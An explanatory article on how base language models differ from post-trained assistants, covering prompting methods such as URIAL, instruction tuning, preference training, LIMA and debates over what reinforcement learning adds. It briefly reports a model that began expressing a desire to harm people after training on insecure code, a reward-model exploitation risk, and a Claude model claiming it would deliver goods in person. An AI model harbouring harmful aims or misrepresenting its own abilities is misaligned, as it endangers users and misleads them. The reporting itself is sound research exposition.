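Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. If a notice has 100,000 copies in the corpus, removing any one of them would barely change the model. Matches for short, generic phrases are even weaker evidence, because the model may not have copied them.

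A failed search is also inconclusive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke the copied passage into shorter runs that many documents shared, and for longer passages the true source often no longer ranked first. But a closing notice with a different number of days would break only at the number, and the words after it, "days old and is no longer open for replies", would still lead to forum pages.

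The comparison described earlier, between models trained with and without forum pages, would give stronger evidence, especially if their training text were otherwise the same. *Influence functions* are statistical methods for estimating the effect of individual training examples without retraining the model, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

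### How to measure the rate of moderation notices

None of these studies measured how often a base model replies to a question with a moderation notice. The closest figure is for the Vaughn Live guidelines, but GPT-2 XL generated those without being asked a question.

An OLMo base model would suit such a measurement because its training text is public. The test could use 2,000 questions from old forum threads, after a search to check that none of them is in the training text. Recent threads would be less suitable because many would not be old enough to have a closing notice. The model would receive each question in three forms: the title alone, the full post, and the title followed by "A:". Sampling 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 would produce 100,000 replies for every form.

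A program could then search the replies for known closing notices, removal messages and bot signatures, accepting any number where a notice gives the thread's age. Someone would need to read the matches, as well as a random sample of the other replies to estimate how many notices the program missed. The results should distinguish replies that open with a notice from those where one appears later.

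If the true rate were 0.8%, as in the invented example, 100,000 independent replies would give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The real error would be larger because replies to the same question are similar, so adding questions would help more than adding replies per question. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a rate of 0.1% would produce at least one notice in 3,000 independent replies about 95% of the time, so finding none would suggest a lower rate.

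For very rare notices, a researcher can instead put a known notice after the question and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The product is the chance that a reply opens with exactly that notice, even if that chance is one in a billion. Adding the chances for a list of different notices gives a minimum for the overall rate, because the list will not include every wording.

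For comparison, the researcher could process the same threads with the corpus's own extractor and filters, then count how often a notice comes directly after the question. If the model's rate were similar, it would be predicting forum pages accurately, but if its rate were much higher, it would be writing notices more often than forums do.

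## Why is such a model a poor chatbot, and how far does careful prompting help?

People who try a base model as a chatbot often find that it answers correctly and then keeps writing. In *A large amount of irrelevant information is generated*, kennethxian (2023) describes asking an early Yi model from the Chinese company 01.AI what 1+1 equals. The model answered 2 and added a lot of unrelated text. A contributor to the project explained that the first public Yi releases were only base models. A sum like this usually appears in a longer document, such as a worksheet or a lesson, so ending the document after the "2" would be a poor prediction.

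In the thread *How to stop Llama from generating follow-up questions and excessive conversation*, a user reports a similar problem with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which made up questions and answered them itself. The user's prompt already asked for a concise answer of at most three sentences. A base model could keep to that limit in each answer and still write a second question, because it predicts both speakers, and in a transcript the person's next turn follows the answer. Switching from the base model to the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further as an assistant, solved the problem.

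*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures of a base model: it may repeat the question, add more questions, give background to the question, or answer it incoherently or unhelpfully. All of these are common on web pages that contain a question.

### The wrong speaker and the wrong standard

A base model may also answer as if it were a person. If asked about the rusty pan, it might recommend what its grandmother used, because most first-person advice on the web comes from people, and a good prediction of a forum thread includes their habits and histories. Further training doesn't entirely remove this tendency. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

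The quality of a reply tends to match the quality of the prompt. A careless question usually comes from a page with careless answers, and a page full of wrong answers will probably have another one next. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) showed how strong this effect can be in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades replies from 1 to 10. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 without any sample answers, and 7.81 when six sample questions and answers came before each test question. When they shifted the sample answers by one place, so that each sample question had the answer to a different one, the score fell to 2.13. The same change lowered the score of another base model, Mistral 7B v0.2, by less, from 7.43 to 5.59.

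### Common errors and TruthfulQA

A base model also repeats mistakes that are common in its training text, as the earlier professor experiment showed. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) supplied the 817 questions for that experiment, which cover subjects including health, law, finance and politics. People answered 94% of them truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model.

Larger models may have done worse because they had learned the web's errors better, but *TruthfulQA* also considers that the questions may happen to exploit some other weakness of large models. In that case the errors would not result directly from predicting web text well.

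Later scores need careful interpretation because many come from a multiple-choice version of the test. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. The wording of the answers helps identify the true ones. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a new multiple-choice version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The flaw doesn't affect the original 58%, which comes from answers the models wrote themselves.

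### Changing the expected document

Several remedies work without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. Most add text to the prompt to make a helpful answer a more likely continuation.

The simplest prompting method is question-and-answer formatting. In the invented example, the label "A:" made a direct answer far more likely. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used a similar template, with headings to mark where the request ends and the answer begins, and found that it consistently got base models to respond. The responses were still poor. With the template alone, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 3.05 out of 5 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety, while Meta's chat version scored 4.10 and 5.00. A label makes an answer likely, but it gives the model little indication of who is answering or how well.

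Naming a source further narrows the kinds of document the model might continue. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) needed millions of machine-written texts to test detection software. Their prompts for models that continue text introduced the full text of a document and gave its title and website, such as a recipe from allrecipes.com or a news article from bbc.com. In terms of the mixture formula, the website's name removes most of the uncertainty about the kind of page, and the words "full text" suggest that the page's main content comes next.

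Dugan and colleagues write that continuation models "benefit greatly" when the prompt includes the name of the site. They based this on reading 10 outputs per model for each type of text, over two rounds, and looking for repetition and other obvious faults. They did not measure the improvement. Their group of continuation models also included a version of GPT-3 with further training and Cohere's *command* model, as well as true base models. The improved prompts did not eliminate repetition. On a measure of repetitiveness where human writing scored 7.6, Mistral's base model scored 19.1 and its chat version 9.2.

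Naming reddit.com in a prompt makes the model more likely to write in the style of a Reddit post, but it could also make AutoModerator's signature more likely. For a question about a rusty pan, it would be better to name a cookery magazine.

*Stop sequences* end the reply without changing the model's predictions. The software checks the output for a chosen string, such as the label that opens the user's next turn, and ends the reply when the string appears. The Llama 3 user's problem is useful here, because if the model goes on to write the person's next question, the label before that question shows where the answer ended. The method fails if the model omits the labels, and it can't remove a closing notice that comes before the next label.

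### Fourteen conversations with an assistant

A longer prompt can establish both the format and the speaker's character. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt at this by researchers at Anthropic. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put these before the user's request and used "Human:" as the stop sequence.

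A document that opens with fourteen such conversations will probably continue with a fifteenth of the same kind. Forum threads and worksheets, with their notices and exercises, become unlikely. The next speaker is now most likely to be an assistant that has consistently given good answers.

Askell and colleagues tested the prompt on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless response in about 200 pairs that the researchers had written, and larger models did better still. The models also improved on harmful requests, although none of the prompt's fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing one. When the models continued 1,000 openings of web text, half of them toxic, the prompt reduced the toxicity of the continuations, which otherwise increased with model size.

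The prompt improved the largest models only slightly on TruthfulQA, though larger models now seemed to do better than smaller ones. A prompt made of TruthfulQA's own examples helped much more, so Askell and colleagues doubted that the test is difficult in itself. They used the multiple-choice version, so some of the gain could come from a prompt that favours cautious wording.

Contractors also compared the models in conversation, choosing the more helpful and honest of two replies in about 6,000 comparisons. Models prompted with only one sample conversation did somewhat worse than those prompted with all fourteen. Askell and colleagues left out unprompted models because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop sequence. The experiment therefore does not measure how much better a prompted model is than an unprompted one.

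The prompt had costs. It made small models worse at writing code, though it helped the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It also took up a large part of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once. To save that space, Askell and colleagues tried *context distillation*, which does change the weights. It trains a copy of the model to predict, with no prompt, what the original predicts with one. If C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the copy, training minimises

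L = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of the loss.

Training directly on the prompt would have a different result. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will continue with 64. Training on that list only makes the model more likely to produce such lists, so it would not lead the model to start a new document with 64. The distilled models came close to the prompted ones, although contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

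Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have a more basic limit. A prompted model may imitate an honest expert from its training text without being accurate about itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight. The fictional assistant's abilities come from the text the model learned to predict, and the software running the model may not have them.

### How different are the words of a tuned model?

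Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tried to do the same with much less text. They first measured how much a chat model's word choices differ from its base model's. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 test requests with greedy decoding. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the same request and preceding words, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

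The base model ranked the token the chat model chose first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models mostly agreed on words with factual content, such as the name of a dog breed. Their disagreements were often over words that set the tone or structure of a reply, including "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that begin a refusal. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

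The percentages make the two models look more alike than they would be in use. In a reply of 250 tokens, about 20 would fall outside the base model's top three predictions. The base model was also continuing the chat model's words, so the comparison shows how well it continues an answer that has already begun. The differences were largest in the first few tokens, which determine whether an answer begins.

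### Three worked examples

The agreement in later tokens suggests that a base model needs help mainly with getting started. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues built a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL to provide that help. It contains a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three fixed requests with example answers. The answers open in a friendly way, list numbered points where appropriate and end with a short summary. One answers a request about torturing a friend who stole money by explaining the ethical problem and offering better ways to deal with the theft.

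They scored the results on their own collection of 1,000 requests. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 5, over six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples worked slightly better than the developers' own training. The style of the examples mattered, as three plain question-and-answer examples raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 2.90 to 3.18.

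The grading may favour URIAL somewhat, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 graded the replies, and Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had modelled the style of their examples on those two models. However, human judges agreed with the models' preferences in 87.8% of comparisons between pairs of replies. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues say further training may still be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

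### Does prompting match instruction tuning?

*Instruction tuning* is further training on requests paired with good responses. Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench to compare URIAL, on a wider range of base models, with models that had received this and other post-training. Each MT-Bench conversation has two turns, a request and a follow-up. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
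|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL was ahead on the first turn only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had used in their own tests. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the score with URIAL barely changed on the first turn, while the tuned version gained about 1.6 points. URIAL's early success therefore seems to owe something to the weakness of the tuned models it was up against. (OpenAI's own comparison of InstructGPT with a prompted GPT-3 had also favoured further training.)

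The low second-turn scores are to be expected from a model that predicts documents. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so the prompt contains no example of the assistant handling a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

Their other experiments with the examples fit the same explanation. Showing Llama 3.1 8B the three requests without the answers lowered its first-turn score from 6.25 to 4.48, perhaps because a list of requests looks like a worksheet. Showing the answers without the requests raised it to 6.83, close to the 6.95 it scored with the complete examples. The answers evidently provide most of the useful information about what kind of text should come next.

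Part of URIAL's advantage came from the decoding settings, so a fair test of a prompt has to use the same settings with and without it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding) and a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did worse at higher temperatures, while the tuned version did about equally well at every temperature.

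Zhao and colleagues added examples to the prompt from a high-quality set of 4,000, and first-turn scores stopped improving after about 10 to 30. Choosing the examples carefully was more efficient. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more rounds brought it to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27. They chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, so the gain on other requests could be smaller.

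They also used the same examples for instruction tuning, to compare training on a small set of examples with putting it in the prompt. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods scored nearly the same on the first turn with up to 50 examples, but only tuning kept improving beyond that. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. On the second turn, tuning was better for both models, even though the tuning examples were also single exchanges. Someone who has a dozen good examples and asks only single questions loses little by prompting instead of tuning, but a chatbot also has to handle follow-up questions.

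### Where base models do better

Some tasks need the variety that makes a base model hard to use as a chatbot. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares base Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions: Meta's Instruct model and three made with methods from Tulu, an open post-training project. The paper tests each model at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

In the first test, West and Potts prompted each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to choose. The base models' answers were much closer to an even spread, with a deviation roughly a tenth of the tuned models' or less. Their most common answer was also 7, so the preference probably comes from pretraining and grows stronger with further training. Raising the temperature of the 8B tuned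 models did not spread their answers as evenly as the base model's, because much of the probability moved to text that wasn't a valid answer.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, three of the tuned 70B models spread their numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and contain none only about once in 650 attempts. The base models' sequences also most often contained three repeats, but every tuned model's sequences most often contained none.

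The second test used games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70B models.

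| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, trained on example responses | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, trained on preferences | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full method | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was the least predictable of the five but still far from random. In rock paper scissors, its most likely move typically had a probability of about 0.5, whereas an ideal player would choose each move one third of the time. The 8B base model also beat its tuned versions in both games.

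For the third test, the 70B models wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, the most preferred on one and the most pleasant on none. Its poems had the lowest median rank for preference. The test was small, with five poems per model on each subject, and comparing only the top poems favours a model whose work varies a lot in quality.

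West and Potts had to make allowances for the base model's weaknesses as a chatbot. They sometimes reworded its instructions to give more context, because it often responds poorly to direct commands. They also discarded numbers that did not fit the request and kept generating poems until they had 20 of the right length. The scores therefore measure the quality of the base model's usable outputs and do not reflect how many attempts they took.

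## What does further training change?

A prompt such as URIAL works only while it is in the input. Post-training changes the model's weights, so the model can answer a question without such a prompt. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and often continues with training on people's preferences between replies.

Instruction tuning can use the same next-token loss as pretraining, applied to different text. In the earlier example, an answer followed a question on 30 of 100 pages, and the average loss was lowest when the model gave an answer a probability of 0.3. In a tuning set, an answer follows every question, so the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1.

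### One training example

Suppose one example pairs the question about the rusty pan with the advice about steel wool. A program first puts both into a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where each turn begins and ends. The template in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has six parts: a token for the beginning of the text, a label for the user, the request, a label for the assistant, the response, and an end token.

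The model reads all six parts, but the loss usually covers only the response and the end token. With k examples, training minimises

L = −(1/k) Σ ln p(responseᵢ | requestᵢ)

where each response includes its end token. If everything before the answer takes up 20 tokens and the answer takes up 45, the loss counts 46 predictions. The 20 earlier tokens affect those predictions as context, but training doesn't adjust the model to predict them. Developers leave them out because they want a model that writes answers, not users' questions. The convention isn't essential: Hewitt and colleagues mention a study by Shi and colleagues in which results improved when the loss covered the requests too.

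Training with an end token teaches the model to stop at the end of an answer rather than the end of a document. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a new end-of-turn token with no meaning from pretraining. The template from Hewitt and colleagues instead reuses the base model's end-of-text token. In both cases, the software ends the reply when the model produces the token.

| Fault in a base model | What mainly removes it | How |
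|---|---|---|
| Continuing the question or adding more questions | The template and the paired examples | An answer follows the assistant label in every example |
| Running on after the answer | The end-of-turn token | The loss counts this token at the end of every response |
| Writing a moderation notice | The choice of responses | Clean responses contain no notices, so training moves probability away from them |
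| Answering carelessly or unhelpfully | Good responses, then preference training | Training raises the probability of replies that people prefer |

The row about notices is inferred from how the loss works, not measured. Because probabilities sum to one, instruction tuning can make notices rarer by making answers more likely, without ever showing the model a notice marked as wrong. In the running example, an answer begins 30% of replies and a notice about 0.8%. If tuning raises answers to 99.9% and shrinks everything else in proportion, the notice falls to about 1 reply in 90,000. But if the tuning responses come from forums and still have notices attached, training will make those notices more likely.

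### InstructGPT and human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the three stages of preference training that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the first, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples.

The contractors then compared outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between 4 and 9 replies from best to worst. A ranking of 9 replies contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI used the pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score r. The loss for one pair is

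−ln σ(r_better − r_worse), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first reply. A difference of 2 gives an 88% chance.

The last stage was *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its own outputs. The tuned model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the model's probabilities close to those of the instruction-tuned version, to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because without it the model got worse at some standard tests.

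Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had sample answers in its prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model is unlikely to have known more than a model over 100 times its size, so labellers were probably responding to the kind of text it wrote. On TruthfulQA, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although InstructGPT models generally did better than GPT-3.

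Further training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks, but the resulting model was only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. It was worse than the version tuned on the contractors' 13,000 examples.

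InstructGPT still made mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question, and it hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that preference training partly caused the hedging, because they had told the labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

Preference training can penalise a moderation notice directly, but only if one appears among the replies that labellers compare. With 4 to 9 replies for each of 33,000 prompts, labellers would see between 132,000 and 297,000 replies. At a rate of 1 in 90,000, only two or three of these would contain a notice. Nearly all of the reduction in notices would therefore have come from the clean responses in the first stage.

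### LIMA's thousand examples

To test how small the tuning set could be, Zhou and colleagues tuned a base LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Under their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and further training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In terms of the mixture formula, this would mean that further training teaches the model which kinds of document to continue.

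Three-quarters of the examples came from websites, including 400 from Stack Exchange and 200 from the how-to site wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues removed many signs of where the answers had come from. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, and they changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer". They didn't take answers from the question forum r/AskReddit, because the most popular ones are often jokes.

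People who compared assistants' replies to 300 prompts judged LIMA's reply equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an OpenAI model with preference training. A comparison of single replies is weak evidence of how well LIMA handles difficult tasks or long conversations. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set greatly improved its conversations.

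In related tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, better responses and more varied requests helped, but adding more examples of the same sort didn't. But a later paper, *Represented but misread* (2026), cites research in which the gains from post-training kept growing with the amount of data, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison with URIAL had a similar result.

### Training on answers without questions

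Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs to see requests during tuning. They took LIMA's training set, deleted every request and trained two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on the responses alone. Each response followed an empty user turn. This training can teach a model what good responses look like, but the data has no examples of which response belongs to which request.

They compared the results with the same base models after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's examples. A language model judged which reply in each pair was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The table also includes their tests with narrow tasks and hand-written rules.

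| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama 2 7B | Win rate, OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Trained on responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Trained on maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| No training, three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not reported |

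Training on responses alone came close to ordinary instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for this result. The words "user" and "assistant" in the template might have cued the model to answer, but with the labels "A" and "B" instead, Llama 2 7B still won 41.8% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version. About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by restating the request, which could have taught the model the connection between requests and responses. With the restatements removed, OLMo 7B won 43.3% of its comparisons.

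A further test suggests why the training did not need to include requests. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives a request's own response a higher probability than a response to another request. The base Llama 2 7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. The base model had already learned which answers fit which questions, but it gave other continuations, such as more questions, a higher probability than any of the answers. Training on responses makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing knowledge then favours the right one.

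### Training on a single task

Training on a narrow task, such as writing poems or Python programs, can also lead a model to answer other kinds of request, even though poems and programs are bad responses to most of them. A model trained on 571 poems gave an ordinary prose explanation when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on maths problems usually answered in prose too, but it often finished with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training set do. It followed the style of those solutions more fully when a request resembled a maths problem.

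The exception was the model trained on chess games, which replied to nearly everything with a chess game, possibly because almost all the games begin with one of a few moves. If training makes one opening nearly certain, the rest of the game is the most likely continuation.

### Three rules instead of training

Hewitt and colleagues then left the base model's weights alone and changed its probabilities with rules they had written by hand. At every step, a token w gets a score r(w), and the new probability is

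p_new(w) = p_base(w) × exp(r(w)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A token with no score has r = 0. The three rules make the response end sooner, change the scores of 15 particular tokens, and discourage repetition.

| Rule | Tokens affected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| End sooner | The end token | 15 × tokens written / 250 |
| Change 15 tokens | Two forms of the left angle bracket, and the vertical bar | −4 |
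| | Two forms of "I" | −5 |
| | "We" | −3 |
| | "What" | −3 (−5 in the published code) |
| | "should" | −6 |
| | Six layout tokens, such as list markers and line breaks, and the exclamation mark | +1 |
| Avoid repetition | Every token already in the response | −1.5 |

A score of −5 divides a token's chances by about 148 relative to a token with no score. After 100 tokens, the end token's score is 6, which multiplies its chances by about 400. The brackets and vertical bar come from the template's markers, which the base model tended to repeat. Hewitt and colleagues lowered "I", "We" and "should" because the base model often used them to begin a mistaken refusal. For the pan question, the penalty on "I" would also make the model less likely to continue Kay's yard-sale story, and the penalty on "What" would make it less likely to produce another question.

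The win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4% with all three rules. It was 10.4% without the end-token rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the 15 token changes. The rules contain nothing about cooking, history or how to answer a question, so any useful content in the replies must come from the base model.

A very small change in the probabilities can therefore produce a change in behaviour this large. The result is still far from 50%, and the opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample replies in the main text a really good answer, though they didn't choose the samples for quality. The rules also don't specifically address the closing notice, since neither "This" nor "thread" is among the 15 tokens.

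From the tests on narrow tasks, the researchers conclude that a developer who tunes a model to write only poetry or code may have produced a general chatbot by accident, and should test it as one.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues propose a similar idea about character, the *persona selection model*. A base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response to that request.

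The best evidence for this view comes from training with odd side effects. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model also began to express a desire to harm people. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples made the model more likely to play malicious characters in general. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect.

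Further training is like the updating in the worked example with the "A:" label, except that the update is permanent. Taken literally, this comparison would mean that a tuned model is still purely a predictor of text, with new probabilities for who is speaking. Marks and colleagues think that conclusion is too strong. Most of the internal features found in chat models also exist in their base models, but a few exist only after post-training, and these often relate to refusals or to the chat template's markers.

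Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether further training can teach new abilities. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it is complete or will stay accurate as post-training grows.

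*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a way to make such claims measurable, using the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform well on a task. For some tasks, a few kilobytes were enough to adapt a pretrained model. In other cases, a base model needed a program of megabytes or gigabytes to perform well, and post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte. On this measure, post-training makes an ability much easier to reach, which is a real change even if the base model already had the ability.

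### Reinforcement learning and hard problems

Researchers disagree most about models trained to solve mathematics and programming problems. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. To find out what this training adds, researchers compare *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples solves a problem. It is calculated in the same way as the chance that a long output contains at least one notice.

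Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of samples. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 70% of samples and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 35%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several groups of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Without examples in the prompt, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies, but enough samples usually included correct ones. Lucky guesses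 don't explain much of this, because 24 of the 25 hardest school maths problems that one base model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The paper also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

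*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined where in a model's output the training makes a difference. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter base model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

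The first words of the reply mattered a lot. The trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often started calculating at once or continued the chat template. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with "Alright", its success rate rose to 13.2%, so that one token produced 35% of the gain from further training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. Zhang and colleagues may have found a smaller effect because their problems were harder.

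Further training can teach a model a lot even if it changes only a small share of tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves and still have no simple way to find the other 5%. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's success rate was 18.4% when they used the trained model's tokens at the points where the two models disagreed, but 14.7% when they used the base model's own most likely token there. The trained model was supplying tokens that the base model would rarely choose by itself.

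Other results from 2026 support the view that reinforcement learning can add ability:

- In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, training made hard problems reliably solvable within 16 attempts. The base model could not practically solve them even with 1,024.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counted 538 cases across five models where the base model failed 256 times. Training made 226 of them solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so about 38 others must have become unsolved.
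- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found newly solvable problems, and blames overtraining for the fall in success at 256 attempts.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models to use a search tool. On one type of search question they gained five problems and lost one, but on mathematics, which was not in the training, they gained three and lost three.

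Counts of newly solved problems depend on how many attempts the base model gets. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of samples has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the 226 cases may have been within the base model's reach. Allowing more attempts can't by itself show whether an ability is new, because a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, including a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. A reasonable standard is whether the base model succeeds within a practical number of attempts, and by that standard the controlled study is good evidence of new ability.

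*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) uses a looser test, counting a gain as new knowledge if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets them all wrong. Even so, it finds that such gains are rare and that training mostly makes models finish their answers and get them right more reliably. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. The dispute matters less for the rusty pan question because a base model can already answer it, and Hewitt and colleagues' experiments show that very little has to change for the model to usually answer it.

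### Document prediction in tuned models

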